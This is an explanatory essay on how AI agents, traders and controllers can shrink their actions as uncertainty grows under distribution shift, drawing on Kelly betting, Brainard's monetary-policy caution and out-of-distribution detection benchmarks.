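# How AI agents adjust the size of their actions when inputs move outside the training distribution

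## The problem and the parts of a solution

An AI agent repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions that change them. Most agents learn how to act from experience, and their predictions are reliable only in situations that resemble that experience. In unfamiliar situations, an agent may keep acting at full strength on unreliable predictions. One remedy is to shrink each action as the agent's uncertainty grows. For example, a robot slows down, a trading program cuts its position, and a software agent takes only steps it can undo.

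Take a delivery robot that has learned to drive in the dry corridors of a hospital. Its policy, the rule by which an agent chooses an action from what it has observed, turns camera images and wheel readings into a speed and a steering angle. Thousands of runs have shown that 1.5 metres per second is fast enough to be useful and slow enough to brake in time. One morning a cleaner mops a corridor. The robot enters at its usual speed and brakes for a trolley 40 centimetres ahead. On a dry floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6 it would need about 19 centimetres to stop. On the wet floor, at 0.2, it needs about 57, and it hits the trolley. (Stopping distance is v²/2μg, for speed v, friction μ and gravity g, leaving out reaction time.)

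The robot has encountered a distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent was trained on and those it now faces. It may also have received an out-of-distribution input, an observation of a kind that was rare or absent in the training data, such as glare from a wet floor. The two often occur together, but not always. In dim light, a wet floor can look exactly like a dry one, so the driving conditions have changed but the camera image hasn't. New posters on the wall make the image unfamiliar without making the driving any harder.

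### A change in the view or a change in the floor

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) divides each step of an agent's interaction with the world into five parts that can shift separately. (Reinforcement learning is training by trial, error and reward.) The parts are the state in which the agent starts, how a state produces an observation, how the policy runs on its hardware, how the world responds to an action, and how rewards arise. The observation and the response matter most for the size of actions. A smeared lens changes what a robot sees but not how the world responds to its actions. Water on the floor changes p(s′ | s, a), the probability of ending up in state s′ after taking action a in state s, so the same brake command leads to a different state.

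Under this definition, a shift requires a change in the rule that generates events. If obstacles move one cell per step under a fixed rule, each scene is new but no shift has occurred. A shift occurs if they start moving two cells per step.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) define "out-of-distribution" more narrowly, as a severe change to the decision problem, especially to how the world responds. They treat sensor noise as a separate, better understood problem. They also point out that learned policies tend to produce unpredictable outputs in out-of-distribution situations without signalling any uncertainty, so designers have to add that signal themselves.

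The disagreement over labels matters less than whether an agent can detect a change without acting. It can often detect a smeared lens just by looking, but it may have to act before it can detect a change in grip. Wibowo and colleagues describe a case in which looking cannot reveal the change at all. At first, the agent begins seven runs in ten on the left, and its camera reports the side correctly. Then the share beginning on the left falls to three in ten, and at the same time the camera starts swapping left and right. The image "left" still appears 70 per cent of the time, so counting images cannot distinguish the two situations. The agent can detect the change by moving, because its first movement appears to go the wrong way.

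### Noise and model uncertainty

Noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, is randomness in outcomes that more data would not remove. For example, visitors step out of a ward door at unpredictable moments. From a thousand more mornings of data, the robot could learn how often this happens, but not whether somebody is about to step out now. Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from the agent's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. The robot has this kind of uncertainty about the grip of a wet floor, which has a definite value that the robot hasn't learned.

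*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that the border between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends partly on the model, because a richer model can resolve uncertainty that is irreducible in a simpler one. For example, small variations in braking distance look completely random to a robot without a humidity sensor, but much less so to a robot with one.

Only model uncertainty should be expected to indicate that an input is unfamiliar, because a network's noise estimates are themselves learned from the training data. The network learns to estimate large noise on the kinds of input where its training errors were large, but training doesn't determine what it will estimate on inputs unlike any of them. Model uncertainty is how much the prediction would vary among all the models that fit the training data about equally well. Those models have to agree where data are plentiful, but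 can disagree where there are none.

Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, measured model uncertainty and estimated noise in networks that estimate depth from a photograph or label each pixel by what it shows. When they moved the depth network to an unrelated set of indoor images, its average model uncertainty rose from 2.78 to 4.87, while its noise estimate barely changed, from 0.485 to 0.461. In the labelling network, which was trained on road scenes, model uncertainty rose almost ninefold on indoor images, and the noise estimate more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264. Noise is therefore a poor and erratic marker of unfamiliarity, but the paper overstates this when it says that noise does not increase on unfamiliar data.

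In the same results, a depth network trained on only a quarter of the training images had a model uncertainty of 7.73 on familiar pictures, well above the fully trained network's 4.87 on unfamiliar ones. The raw number therefore means little without the same network's normal level for comparison.

More data can reduce model uncertainty only if it is the right kind of data, which the agent's ordinary experience may never supply. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case with two locations. All the training data come from location 0, where outcomes are fair coin flips. A hidden bit fixes the outcome at location 1 and has no influence at location 0. However many samples the agent collects at location 0, its uncertainty about location 1 stays at exactly one bit, but a single sample from location 1 removes it. Similarly, the robot may learn nothing about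 wet corridors from another year in dry ones, but it may learn a great deal from a few careful metres on a wet floor.

Noise is still relevant to the size of an action. A robot has good reason to slow down in a crowded corridor even if it has seen a thousand crowds. But a rule that responds only to noise can miss unfamiliar conditions, because they sometimes produce very little noise.

### What counts as a large action

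Action size is how much an action can change or put at stake. For the robot, it is mainly speed, and the stakes grow faster than the speed because doubling the speed quadruples the stopping distance. For a trader, it is the money committed to a position. As long as the trader is too small to move the market, halving the position halves the loss when the price falls.

A software agent can't scale its actions this way, because a delete command can't be multiplied by 0.4. An agent asked to free some disk space can delete one temporary file, a whole folder, or everything its account has permission to reach, and the size of the action is the scope of the command. Whether the command can be reversed also matters, because moving a folder to a recycling bin risks far less than erasing it. To act smaller, the agent has to choose a different command, such as one that covers fewer files, or one that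 lists what it would delete and waits before deleting anything.

### Signal, rule, limit and fallback

Systems that adjust the size of their actions differ widely in their details, but most can be divided into the same four parts.

The uncertainty signal, u, is the number an agent computes to judge how unreliable its predictions are at this moment. A common source is an ensemble, several models trained separately on the same task, whose disagreement serves as the signal. The scaling rule turns that number into a size:

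a = s(u) × a₀

where a₀ is the action the policy has planned, a is the action the agent takes, and s(u) is a factor that usually lies between 0 and 1 and falls as u rises. For the software agent the multiplication is only a figure of speech, and s(u) stands for a choice among narrower commands.

A hard limit is a bound that applies regardless of the signal's value. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot helicopter whose programmers override its learned policy with a fixed collision-avoidance routine whenever it comes too close to the ground. The paper adds that this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand. The last part is the fallback, which is what the agent does when no action of the planned kind is judged safe, such as stopping or handing over to a person. Handing over is difficult because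 the agent also needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer.

One decision in the wet corridor illustrates all four parts. The figures are invented, but the physics is ordinary. The policy plans a speed of 1.5 metres per second. Five models of the robot's motion predict where it will be half a second after braking. Their predictions nearly coincide on dry floors, but spread out here because the glare is new to all five. The designers have scaled the spread so that u = 0 is typical of training and u = 1 is the most they will tolerate. In this case u is 0.4, so the simplest rule, s(u) = 1 − u, multiplies the planned speed by 0.6 and reduces it to 0.9 metres per second. At that speed the robot needs about 21 centimetres to stop on the wet floor, close to the 19 it needs on a dry floor at full speed.

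The robot then applies the speed limit. Its designers require it to be able to stop before hitting any obstacle, even if the coefficient of friction is as low as 0.1. With a trolley 30 centimetres ahead, the limit is 0.77 metres per second, so the robot drives at that speed. Beyond the trolley, it reaches some spilled detergent. The models' predictions now differ so much that u rises above 1, so the rule returns zero and the fallback takes over. The robot stops and calls a porter.

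The limit works even if the signal fails. If the wet floor had looked dry and u had stayed at 0, the rule would have allowed the full 1.5 metres per second, and the limit would still have cut the speed to 0.77. But the limit depends on the assumption that friction is 0.1. On a surface with half that grip, the robot would slide for 60 centimetres.

### Where the idea comes from

Bet sizing is the oldest of these traditions. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) considers a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable wire. Staking everything on every tip maximises expected winnings, but it is certain to ruin the gambler if play continues indefinitely. At even odds, capital grows fastest when the fraction staked equals the share of correct tips minus the share of wrong ones, so a wire that is right 60 per cent of the time justifies betting 20 per cent of the capital. Kelly's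 gambler knows the wire's error rate, so the stake depends only on how noisy the wire is.

As the Banque de France explains it, the economist William Brainard argued in 1967 that a policy maker who is unsure how strongly an instrument works should use less of it than its average effect would suggest, because every extra unit makes the outcome more volatile. Uncertainty about the state of the economy does not justify the same reduction. Control engineers were working on a related problem, how to steer a system while still learning how it responds. Lecture slides from LTH, the engineering faculty at Lund University, date this "dual control" to Feldbaum in 1960. By 1995, when Wittenmark published the overview *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, engineers had developed many approximate solutions. A controller that looks only one step ahead produces what engineers call cautious control. *Stochastic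 Adaptive Control* (Ritschel, 2026), a lecture course at the Technical University of Denmark, gives a law for cautious control that includes the factor b²/(b² + p), where b is the estimated effect of the action and p is the variance of that estimate. This factor scales the action according to model uncertainty. It is 1 when p is zero and one half when p equals b².

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) split the issue into two machine learning problems, safe exploration (how an agent can try things out without disaster) and robustness to distributional change. Its running example is a cleaning robot trained on factory floors and then moved to an office, where its harsh cleaning materials do damage and it may try to wash the pets. Such systems may perform badly and also "wrongly assume that their performance is good". The paper called for systems that often perform well under distributional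 shift and recognise when they are performing badly, ideally so that they can act conservatively or ask a human. Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs and for acting conservatively already existed, but Amodei and colleagues knew of no work that had combined them. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) included both problems in a set of small test environments.

### Two assumptions

The whole scheme depends on the signal rising when danger does. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, state part of this as a requirement that model uncertainty be greater in environments very different from the training environment. They add that an agent should be more uncertain where its skills fail to carry over. This is closer to what safety needs, since a robot should not stop because there are new posters on the wall. A given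 signal may not meet these requirements. Young proves that under some kinds of training, the disagreement within an ensemble shrinks to zero while the real model uncertainty does not change.

It also depends on a smaller action being a safer one, which is plainly true in the wet corridor but doubtful elsewhere. Ritschel describes a "turn-off phenomenon" in cautious control, in which a damped action yields less information about its own effect, so the uncertainty grows. The helicopter's emergency routine is a large action, spinning the propellers to gain altitude, and halving the thrust under uncertainty would make the helicopter fall.

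## Deriving an action size from uncertainty

The rule for the wet corridor, 1 − u, was chosen only for convenience. Designers can instead derive a rule if they can state what they want an agent to achieve and how bad a miss would be. The derivation also shows which assumptions make a smaller action better.

### The mean-variance size

Suppose a trading agent can hold any amount a of an asset, measured as a multiple of its capital. Over a year, each unit gains some average amount plus noise with standard deviation s. The agent estimates the average as m, with uncertainty of standard deviation t. If the noise and the estimation error are independent, their variances add, so the gain from holding a units has a mean of ma and a variance of a²(s² + t²).

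An agent that likes gains and dislikes variance can rank the possible sizes by

ma − (g/2) a²(s² + t²)

where g is its risk aversion. The gain grows in proportion to a and the penalty grows with its square, so a small enough position is always worth holding when m is positive, and a large enough one never is. At the best size the slope, m − ga(s² + t²), is zero, which gives

a = m / (g(s² + t²))

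If the expected gain is 5 per cent (m = 0.05), the noise is 20 per cent (s = 0.2) and g = 1, an agent that is certain of its estimate (t = 0) holds 0.05/0.04 = 1.25 times its capital, borrowing the extra quarter. An agent with t = 0.1 holds 0.05/0.05 = 1.0 times its capital, and one with t = 0.3 holds 0.05/0.13, or about 0.38 times.

Model uncertainty scales the certain agent's position by s²/(s² + t²). If model uncertainty t is half as large as the noise s, it removes only a fifth of the position, but the same t has a much larger effect when there is little noise. If s were 0.05, an agent that accounted only for noise would hold 20 times its capital, and adding t = 0.1 would cut that to 4 times.

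The formula gives both kinds of uncertainty equal weight. *Alpha as Ambiguity* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and Ruffino, 2012) derives a version with a separate aversion to model uncertainty. In the notation used here, the denominator becomes gs² + ht², where h is larger than g if the agent is more averse to model uncertainty than to noise. If h is 3, the position at t = 0.1 falls from 1.0 to 0.71. One argument for a larger h is that noise tends to average out over many actions, whereas a wrong estimate of m pushes them all in the same direction.

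A designer also needs a value for t. In *Bayesian mean-variance analysis*, Bauder, Bodnar and colleagues (2018) calculate the effect of estimating both the means and the variances of several assets from a limited history. The investor solves the usual problem, but with risk aversion multiplied by a constant that depends on the number of assets and observations. With 52 weekly returns and 5 assets, their formula raises risk aversion by about 16 per cent above what the ordinary sample variances would imply. With 40 assets, it multiplies risk aversion by 5.2, because the investor is estimating far more quantities from the same year of data.

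### Kelly's growth rate and errors in the estimate

Mean-variance sizing leaves g to taste. Kelly's gambler, who reinvests everything, gets a value for it from the arithmetic of compounding. If each round multiplies capital by 1 + aX, where X is the gain per unit staked, long-run growth is the average of log(1 + aX). For small gains this is close to the average of aX − a²X²/2, so growth is roughly

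ma − s²a²/2

This is the mean-variance score with g = 1 and t = 0, and the best stake is m/s². The subtracted term is the loss caused by volatility. A 20 per cent gain followed by a 20 per cent loss leaves 96 per cent of the capital. Doubling both swings leaves 84 per cent, so the loss quadruples from 4 to 16 per cent.

Doubling the best stake therefore doubles the expected gain but quadruples the growth lost to variance, which reduces growth to exactly zero. In the example, a stake of 1.25 yields growth of about 3.1 per cent a year and a stake of 2.5 yields none, even though the expected profit at 2.5 is 12.5 per cent a year. A few lucky runs account for that profit, and the typical gambler's capital does not grow. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, calculates the exact figures for a coin that wins 53 per cent of the time at even odds.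 The best stake is 6 per cent of capital, which doubles the money in about 385 bets, and growth reaches zero at just under 12 per cent.

A gambler who overestimates m by a factor of two stakes twice the right amount. Thorp considers three stakes and three possible errors. The table gives the resulting growth, where 1 is the growth from a full Kelly stake on a correct estimate.

| Stake, based on the estimate | True gain is half the estimate | True gain equals the estimate | True gain is 1.5 times the estimate |
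|---|---|---|---|
| Half Kelly | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Full Kelly | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 times Kelly | −0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 |

When the estimated gain is correct, betting half the Kelly stake grows capital as fast as betting 1.5 times the Kelly stake, with a third of the volatility. Half Kelly also keeps capital growing as long as the true gain is more than a quarter of the estimate, while full Kelly requires it to be more than half.

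If the three columns of the table are equally likely, full Kelly still has the highest average growth, 1 against 0.75 for either alternative, so error in the estimate doesn't by itself justify a smaller stake. The mean-variance formula would still shrink the stake, because it penalises the whole spread of results, including the part due to uncertainty about m, which average growth ignores. Fractional Kelly is justified only if the gambler particularly wants to avoid the bottom-left corner of the table or if estimates tend to be too high.

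The estimates people bet on tend to be too high. A trader who tests a hundred strategies and picks the best has probably picked one that was partly lucky. Thorp adds that strategies that really work attract other people's money, which reduces their gains. The standard statistical correction is to shrink the estimate. If true gains vary around zero with variance q, and the estimate has error variance e, the best guess is q/(q + e) times the raw estimate. When errors are as large as the real differences between strategies, that factor is one half, so staking half Kelly on the raw estimate is the same as staking full Kelly on the corrected one. Li (2026) derives a similar ceiling in *The Axiomatic Trader*. Data can support only a limited amount of model fitting and strategy testing, and a trader who has used a fraction k of that limit should stake at most 1/(1 + k) of Kelly, which falls to half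 Kelly when the limit is reached.

Errors in m deserve the most attention. *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing* (Ziemba and MacLean) reports that errors in means matter about 20 times as much as errors in covariances in typical portfolio problems. For a Kelly investor, errors in means, variances and covariances matter in a ratio of about 100 to 3 to 1. The paper also describes an investment that the fund manager Mohnish Pabrai judged to have an 80 per cent chance of at least doubling, a 19 per cent chance of breaking even and a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. The Kelly stake was 97.5 per cent of his wealth, which left very little room for error in the 1 per cent estimate, but Pabrai invested only 10 per cent.

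The right fraction depends on how large the errors are, so no single fraction suits every case. *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (2025) still describes estimation risk as an open issue and proposes mixing two Kelly portfolios instead of holding a fixed fraction of one.

### A controller unsure of its own effect

A trader can stay out of the market, but a controller usually starts with an existing problem, such as a cold room or an inflation rate above target. Brainard's argument for caution applies when such a controller doesn't know exactly how much effect its actions will have.

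The controller wants to move some quantity by a target amount T. An action of size a moves it by Ba + e, where e is noise and the effect B has mean b and variance v. If the cost of a miss is its square, and B and e are independent, the expected cost is

(ba − T)² + a²v + the variance of e

The first term is the squared average miss, and choosing a = T/b would remove it. The second term grows with the action, because a larger action multiplies the uncertainty about B. Setting the slope of the sum to zero gives

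a = bT / (b² + v)

This is the full correction, T/b, multiplied by b²/(b² + v), the same factor that appears in Ritschel's law for cautious control.

Suppose a heating agent has to warm a room by 2 degrees, and one unit of heat adds 1 degree on average with a standard deviation of 0.5, so v = 0.25. The full correction of 2 units has an expected squared miss of 1.0, apart from noise. Brainard's formula gives 1.6 units, which leaves the room 0.4 degrees too cold on average but reduces the expected squared miss to 0.8.

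Uncertainty is a reason to shrink an action only if it grows with the size of the action. The noise e drops out of the answer because it does not grow this way. A draught from an open door, for example, cools the room by the same amount however hard the heater is working. *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty* (Martin, 1999) also finds that noise drops out for a central bank facing random shocks. Noise does reduce the position in the trader's formula, because it comes with the asset and a larger position has more of it.

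Smaller steps do not always add up to a smaller total correction. A controller that closes 80 per cent of the gap in one period can close 80 per cent of what remains in the next. Martin finds that when a shock has a permanent effect on inflation, a cautious central bank in a closed economy can end up making the same cumulative correction as one that knows how strong the effects of its policy are, but over a longer period.

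The result also depends on B and e being independent, as the Reserve Bank of Australia's paper *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) stresses in a more general setting. If their covariance is c, the best action becomes (bT − c)/(b² + v). When c is negative, the heater tends to work better when the room is losing more heat, so heating partly cancels the noise. In the example, c = −0.5 brings the best action back to the full 2 units, and a more negative c makes it larger than the full correction.

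### When uncertainty calls for a stronger response

Uncertainty about how long a disturbance will last works differently from uncertainty about the strength of the remedy. Let a disturbance of size 1 fade to a fraction r of itself in each period, and let the controller take one action, a, whose effect it knows exactly. In the first period the remaining deviation is r − a, then r(r − a), and so on. The squared deviations add up to

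(r − a)² / (1 − r²)

Now suppose r is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. A controller that plans for the average sets a = 0.5, which gives an expected loss of 0.172. The best action is 0.64, which lowers the expected loss to 0.136. The larger action is better because errors last longer when the disturbance does. It reduces the shortfall in that case, in exchange for a larger overcorrection that fades quickly if the disturbance does.

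The Australian paper found the same pattern in a model where the central bank sets a whole path of interest rates, using simulations with a thousand random draws of the uncertain quantity. The best response was weaker than one based on average values when only the effectiveness of policy was uncertain, and stronger when only persistence was uncertain. In the model, the bank cannot learn from the first results and correct its course later.

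In *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, Söderström (2002) found that a stronger policy response can be optimal when the persistence of inflation is uncertain, because it reduces uncertainty about future inflation, while uncertainty about other parameters dampens the response. According to *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023), the idea goes back to Craine in 1979. In *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence*, Brandao-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen (2024) applied it to the euro area and found that interest rates should rise earlier when this uncertainty is high.

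Other people's expectations can also undo the case for caution. The Banque de France describes a 2023 model by Dupraz and colleagues in which firms know that the central bank will respond weakly, so they expect higher inflation and raise their prices. This adds to the shock the central bank is trying to offset. In the one-off version of the model, the central bank can end up raising rates as much as it would have without caution, with inflation further from target. Brainard's heater example doesn't have this problem because expectations about the heater don't affect the room's temperature.

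Worst-case control chooses the action that does best in the worst possible case, rather than on average. If the heater's effect is either 0.5 or 1.5 degrees per unit, with the same mean and variance as before, minimising the average squared miss still gives 1.6 units. Minimising the largest possible miss gives the full 2 units, because the agent then misses by 1 degree either way, and a smaller action would increase the miss if the heater is weak. In the persistence example, the worst-case action is 0.57, again larger than the 0.5 that is best on average.

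Jefferson (2024), speaking as vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, said in *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking* that when policy makers can't put probabilities on the possibilities, guarding against bad outcomes often calls for a stronger response than they would choose under certainty. This is called "anti-attenuation". But a trader who guards against the worst case does less under uncertainty. If the gain per unit could be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.15, buying could lose 0.05 per unit and betting against the asset could lose 0.15, so the trader does nothing. Worst-case reasoning favours doing less when inaction is safe, but often favours doing more when the danger comes from the disturbance itself.

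### When half an action is the worst choice

All the formulas so far assume that value changes smoothly with size, which is not true when there is a fixed cost. Suppose the trader with m = 0.05, s = 0.2 and t = 0 has to pay 0.025 to open a position of any size. The full position of 1.25 is worth 0.031 before the fee and 0.006 after it. Half the position is worth three quarters as much before the fee, 0.023, and loses 0.002 after it. Doing nothing is worth zero, so the half-sized position is the worst of the three. As t rises, the trader should first reduce the position a little and then, when even the best size no longer covers the fee, take no position at all.

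Some actions are useless or harmful when only partly done, so the agent should use its uncertainty to decide whether to act, not how much of the action to carry out. The delivery robot can enter a lift or stay outside, but if it drives halfway in, it blocks the doors. A software agent that converts half the records in a database to a new format may leave a system that neither the old program nor the new one can read. Suppose that, compared with leaving the database alone, a complete conversion is worth 10 if it works and −20 if it fails, while a half-finished one is always worth −20. The agent should convert everything if the chance of success is above two thirds, and otherwise leave the database alone.

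### The conditions for shrinking

A smaller action is the right response to uncertainty only if losses grow faster than the action's size. Speed meets this condition, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. If harm and benefit both grow in proportion to size, halving an action halves both and improves nothing. Deleting files may work this way. If every file is equally likely to be important, deleting half as many does half the damage and frees half the space. An agent that maximises such a payoff should act as much as it can or not at all. Thorp's "bold" gambler, who cares only about expected winnings, stakes everything whether the chance of winning is 51 per cent or 99.

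The zero action also has to be harmless. The trader's formula shrinks towards zero because an agent that holds nothing has no uncertainty about its result. Elsewhere the best-understood action may be something other than zero, and the agent should shrink towards that instead. In Martin's model, the cautious central bank moves the real interest rate less far from its neutral level, rather than pushing the rate itself towards zero. The investor in the model of Bauder and colleagues has to invest all its capital, so uncertainty moves it towards the portfolio with the lowest variance. For a helicopter, the equivalent is the thrust that keeps it hovering. When the safe command isn't zero, a designer should apply a factor such as 0.4 to the difference between the raw command and the safe one, not to the raw command itself.

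Finally, the variance estimate has to be accurate in the agent's current conditions. Suppose the trader believes that t = 0.1 when it is really 0.3. It holds 1.0 instead of 0.38, and its mean-variance score is 0.05 − 0.065 = −0.015, which is worse than holding nothing, even though it allowed for uncertainty. In general, the score turns negative once the true total variance is more than twice the estimate. An estimate can also leave out a kind of event entirely. With an assumed volatility of 15 per cent a year, Thorp's formula gives a holding of 6.2 times one's capital in the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. He advises against it because prices can jump. In October 1987 the S&P 500 fell by about 20 per cent in a single day, and an investor holding 6.2 times their capital would lose all of it in a fall of that size and end up in debt.

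Ordinary statistical estimates of t are weakest on this point. The formula of Bauder and colleagues treats returns as exchangeable, so their order carries no information and next week's return comes from the same distribution as last year's. The allowance for uncertainty therefore shrinks as data accumulate. If the market then changes, a trader with a long history enters the new conditions with a very small t and a position close to full size.

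## Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

The trader with a long history fails in a changed market because its uncertainty estimate describes only the data it has already seen. To take smaller actions in new conditions, an agent needs a measure of unfamiliarity that can rise from one input to the next. It can get this by comparing the predictions of several models, comparing the input with its training data, or acting and comparing the result with its prediction. Trading programs often use a simpler signal, realised volatility (the standard deviation of recent returns), which measures the size of recent swings rather than how unfamiliar the market is.

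### Disagreement between models

Every member of an ensemble receives the same input, usually the current state and sometimes the planned action as well. The signal is the standard deviation of their M predictions:

u(x) = √( (1/M) Σ (fₘ(x) − f̄(x))² )

where fₘ(x) is the prediction of member m and f̄(x) is the average. The members start from different random weights and see the training data in a different order, so they can end up with different answers where data are scarce.

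Suppose five models predict how far the delivery robot will slide when it brakes from 1.5 metres per second. On a dry floor they predict 18, 19, 19, 19 and 20 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 0.6. On a wet floor they predict 15, 24, 33, 42 and 51 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 12.7, twenty times as large. The larger spread is a good reason to slow down. But the true distance on the wet floor is 57 centimetres, more than any of the models predicted, so the spread is useful as a sign that the predictions may be wrong, but not as a measure of how wrong they are. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which tests such signals on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, also advises interpreting the spread this way.

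Now suppose the hospital raises the speed limit to 3 metres per second, when all the training runs were between 1 and 1.5. Over that range, stopping distance rises almost in a straight line, and all five networks extend the line, adding about 25 centimetres for each extra metre per second. They predict 56, 57, 57, 57 and 58 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 0.6 centimetres, the same as on familiar inputs. But stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so the robot slides for 76 centimetres.

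An ensemble can miss an unfamiliar input because it never compares inputs with the training data. It detects the input as unfamiliar only if its members respond to it differently. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that members often respond alike in graph neural networks, which process data about linked points. Separately trained members learned very similar functions and kept agreeing under shifts that increased their errors.

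Young gives another reason to distrust the size of the disagreement. If a linear model has more adjustable weights than data points, training leaves some combinations of weights where they started, so the ensemble members disagree in proportion to the spread of their initial random weights. Doubling that spread doubles the disagreement on the same data. In this linear case, the disagreement is still zero for any input that is a combination of training inputs, so it can help rank inputs by unfamiliarity, but a scaling rule such as 1 − u also needs the size of u to be meaningful.

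Five full networks take five times the computation of one, both in training and at each decision. Running them in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the total computation. Smaller ensembles need less computation but give a less stable estimate of the variance.

### Dropout at run time

Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons so that a network does not rely too heavily on any one of them. If designers leave it on after training, the network gives a slightly different prediction each time it processes the same input, and they can use the variance of these predictions to estimate how unfamiliar the input is. DropConnect is a similar technique that switches off individual connections instead of neurons.

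With dropout, the agent trains and stores only one network but needs many passes per decision. These passes share most of their weights, so their outputs may not differ much. Charpentier and colleagues point out that the variance from dropout provably does not shrink towards zero as data accumulate, so it can stay high on familiar inputs. They also note that neither dropout nor an ensemble of limited size is guaranteed to give a meaningful reading on extreme inputs.

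### Distance, density and reconstruction error

A distance signal would have caught the robot's new speed at once, because the nearest training example is 1.5 metres per second away. A cheap version, the Mahalanobis distance, stores only the mean μ and covariance Σ of the training data and computes

u(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

For a single variable, this is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. If the training speeds average 1.25 metres per second with a standard deviation of 0.15, a speed of 1.5 scores 2.8 and a speed of 3 scores 136.

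Measuring distance from the mean assumes that the data form a single cluster. If a robot has only turned sharply left or sharply right, the mean lies between the two, and driving straight ahead gets the lowest unfamiliarity score. Measuring the distance to the nearest stored examples avoids this error, but the agent has to keep the data and search through them.

A density signal estimates how common inputs like x were in training. Kernel density estimation places a small bump on every training example, adds up the bumps at x, and uses the negative logarithm of the total as the signal. It works when the training data form several separate clusters, but becomes slow and unreliable when inputs have many dimensions. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it, works better on large inputs such as images. Because it was trained to rebuild familiar inputs, a large reconstruction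 error suggests an unfamiliar one, and computing the error takes a single pass through the network. However, a powerful autoencoder may also rebuild unfamiliar inputs well.

All of these signals also respond to harmless novelty, such as the new posters, unless the designers choose features that reflect what affects braking.

### Prediction error after acting

The agent can also predict the next state, act, and measure how wrong the prediction was. After one stop from 3 metres per second, the robot compares the 57 centimetres it expected to slide with the 76 it did. This works even if the floor looks normal, but by then the agent has already taken its first action in the new conditions at full size.

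PEDM, a detector by Haider and colleagues, uses an ensemble of models that each predict a range of possible next states. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested a version that draws several samples from each model's range and measures unfamiliarity as the distance between the actual next state and the closest sample. This distance is large only if every sample is far off, which keeps ordinary noise from triggering the detector.

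Small errors can matter if they persist. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method that Page introduced in 1954, adds them up:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − v − k)

where eₜ is the latest error, v is its normal average and k is an allowance. If the normal error is 2 centimetres, the allowance is 1 and the errors rise to 4, the sum grows by 1 at each step. An alarm set at 10 goes off after ten steps, although no single error was remarkable.

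### Early tests on learning agents

Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to cross a small grid of two rooms and to land a simulated spacecraft. They then moved the start and goal positions, or the landing pad, further and further from where they had been in training. The signal was the uncertainty in the agent's estimate of future reward, and the classifier labelled a situation unfamiliar if the signal exceeded its training average by more than one standard deviation. (If the readings followed a bell curve, this rule would also flag about 16 per cent of familiar situations.)

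They scored the classifier by F1, which combines the share of flagged situations that were unfamiliar with the share of unfamiliar situations that it flagged. The best possible score is 1. On the grid, ensembles of ten output layers on a shared network scored from 0.674 for the smallest change to 0.958 for a large one. Dropout scored between 0.020 and 0.738, with no clear relation to the size of the change. At one point the uncertainty estimated by dropout fell sharply as the agent's performance got worse, so a scaling rule based on it would have enlarged the agent's actions as the agent began to fail.

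In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) changed the physics of two balancing tasks, for example by making gravity up to twenty times stronger, and corrupted the images in the video game Pong. They reported the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher signal than a random familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

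The paper concludes that ensembles work best overall, but its detailed results are mixed. In cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the best ensemble run reached 0.993 when the pole was four times its usual length. Averaged over five runs, the ensemble scored 0.883, almost the same as DropConnect's 0.880. On the pendulum task, the ensemble's best result was 0.619, against 0.727 for dropout. In Pong, the ensemble was far better at detecting motion blur, but DropConnect did slightly better on mild image noise.

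*How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Bykovets, Metz and colleagues, 2022) reports that some uncertainty signals were usually higher for familiar states than for unfamiliar ones. The study altered gravity, friction and body dimensions for simulated walking robots whose policies came from PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. On the four-legged "Ant", disagreement among predictions of future reward scored 0.17 for an ensemble of four and 0.31 for dropout. The score is the probability that an unfamiliar state has a higher reading than a familiar one. At 0.17, the familiar state has the higher reading 83 per cent of the time, so an agent using this signal would generally be more cautious under normal physics than under altered physics.

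The same ensemble method scored 0.97 on a two-legged walker, but only because its policy had collapsed. The robot barely varied its movements, so almost anything else looked unfamiliar, and it earned 129 points compared with 2,959 for an ordinary agent. The paper attributes the poor learning to how the ensemble members shared training data, which works poorly with PPO. Masksembles, a compromise that uses a few fixed patterns of switched-off neurons, scored 0.82 on Ant and kept most of the ordinary agent's reward.

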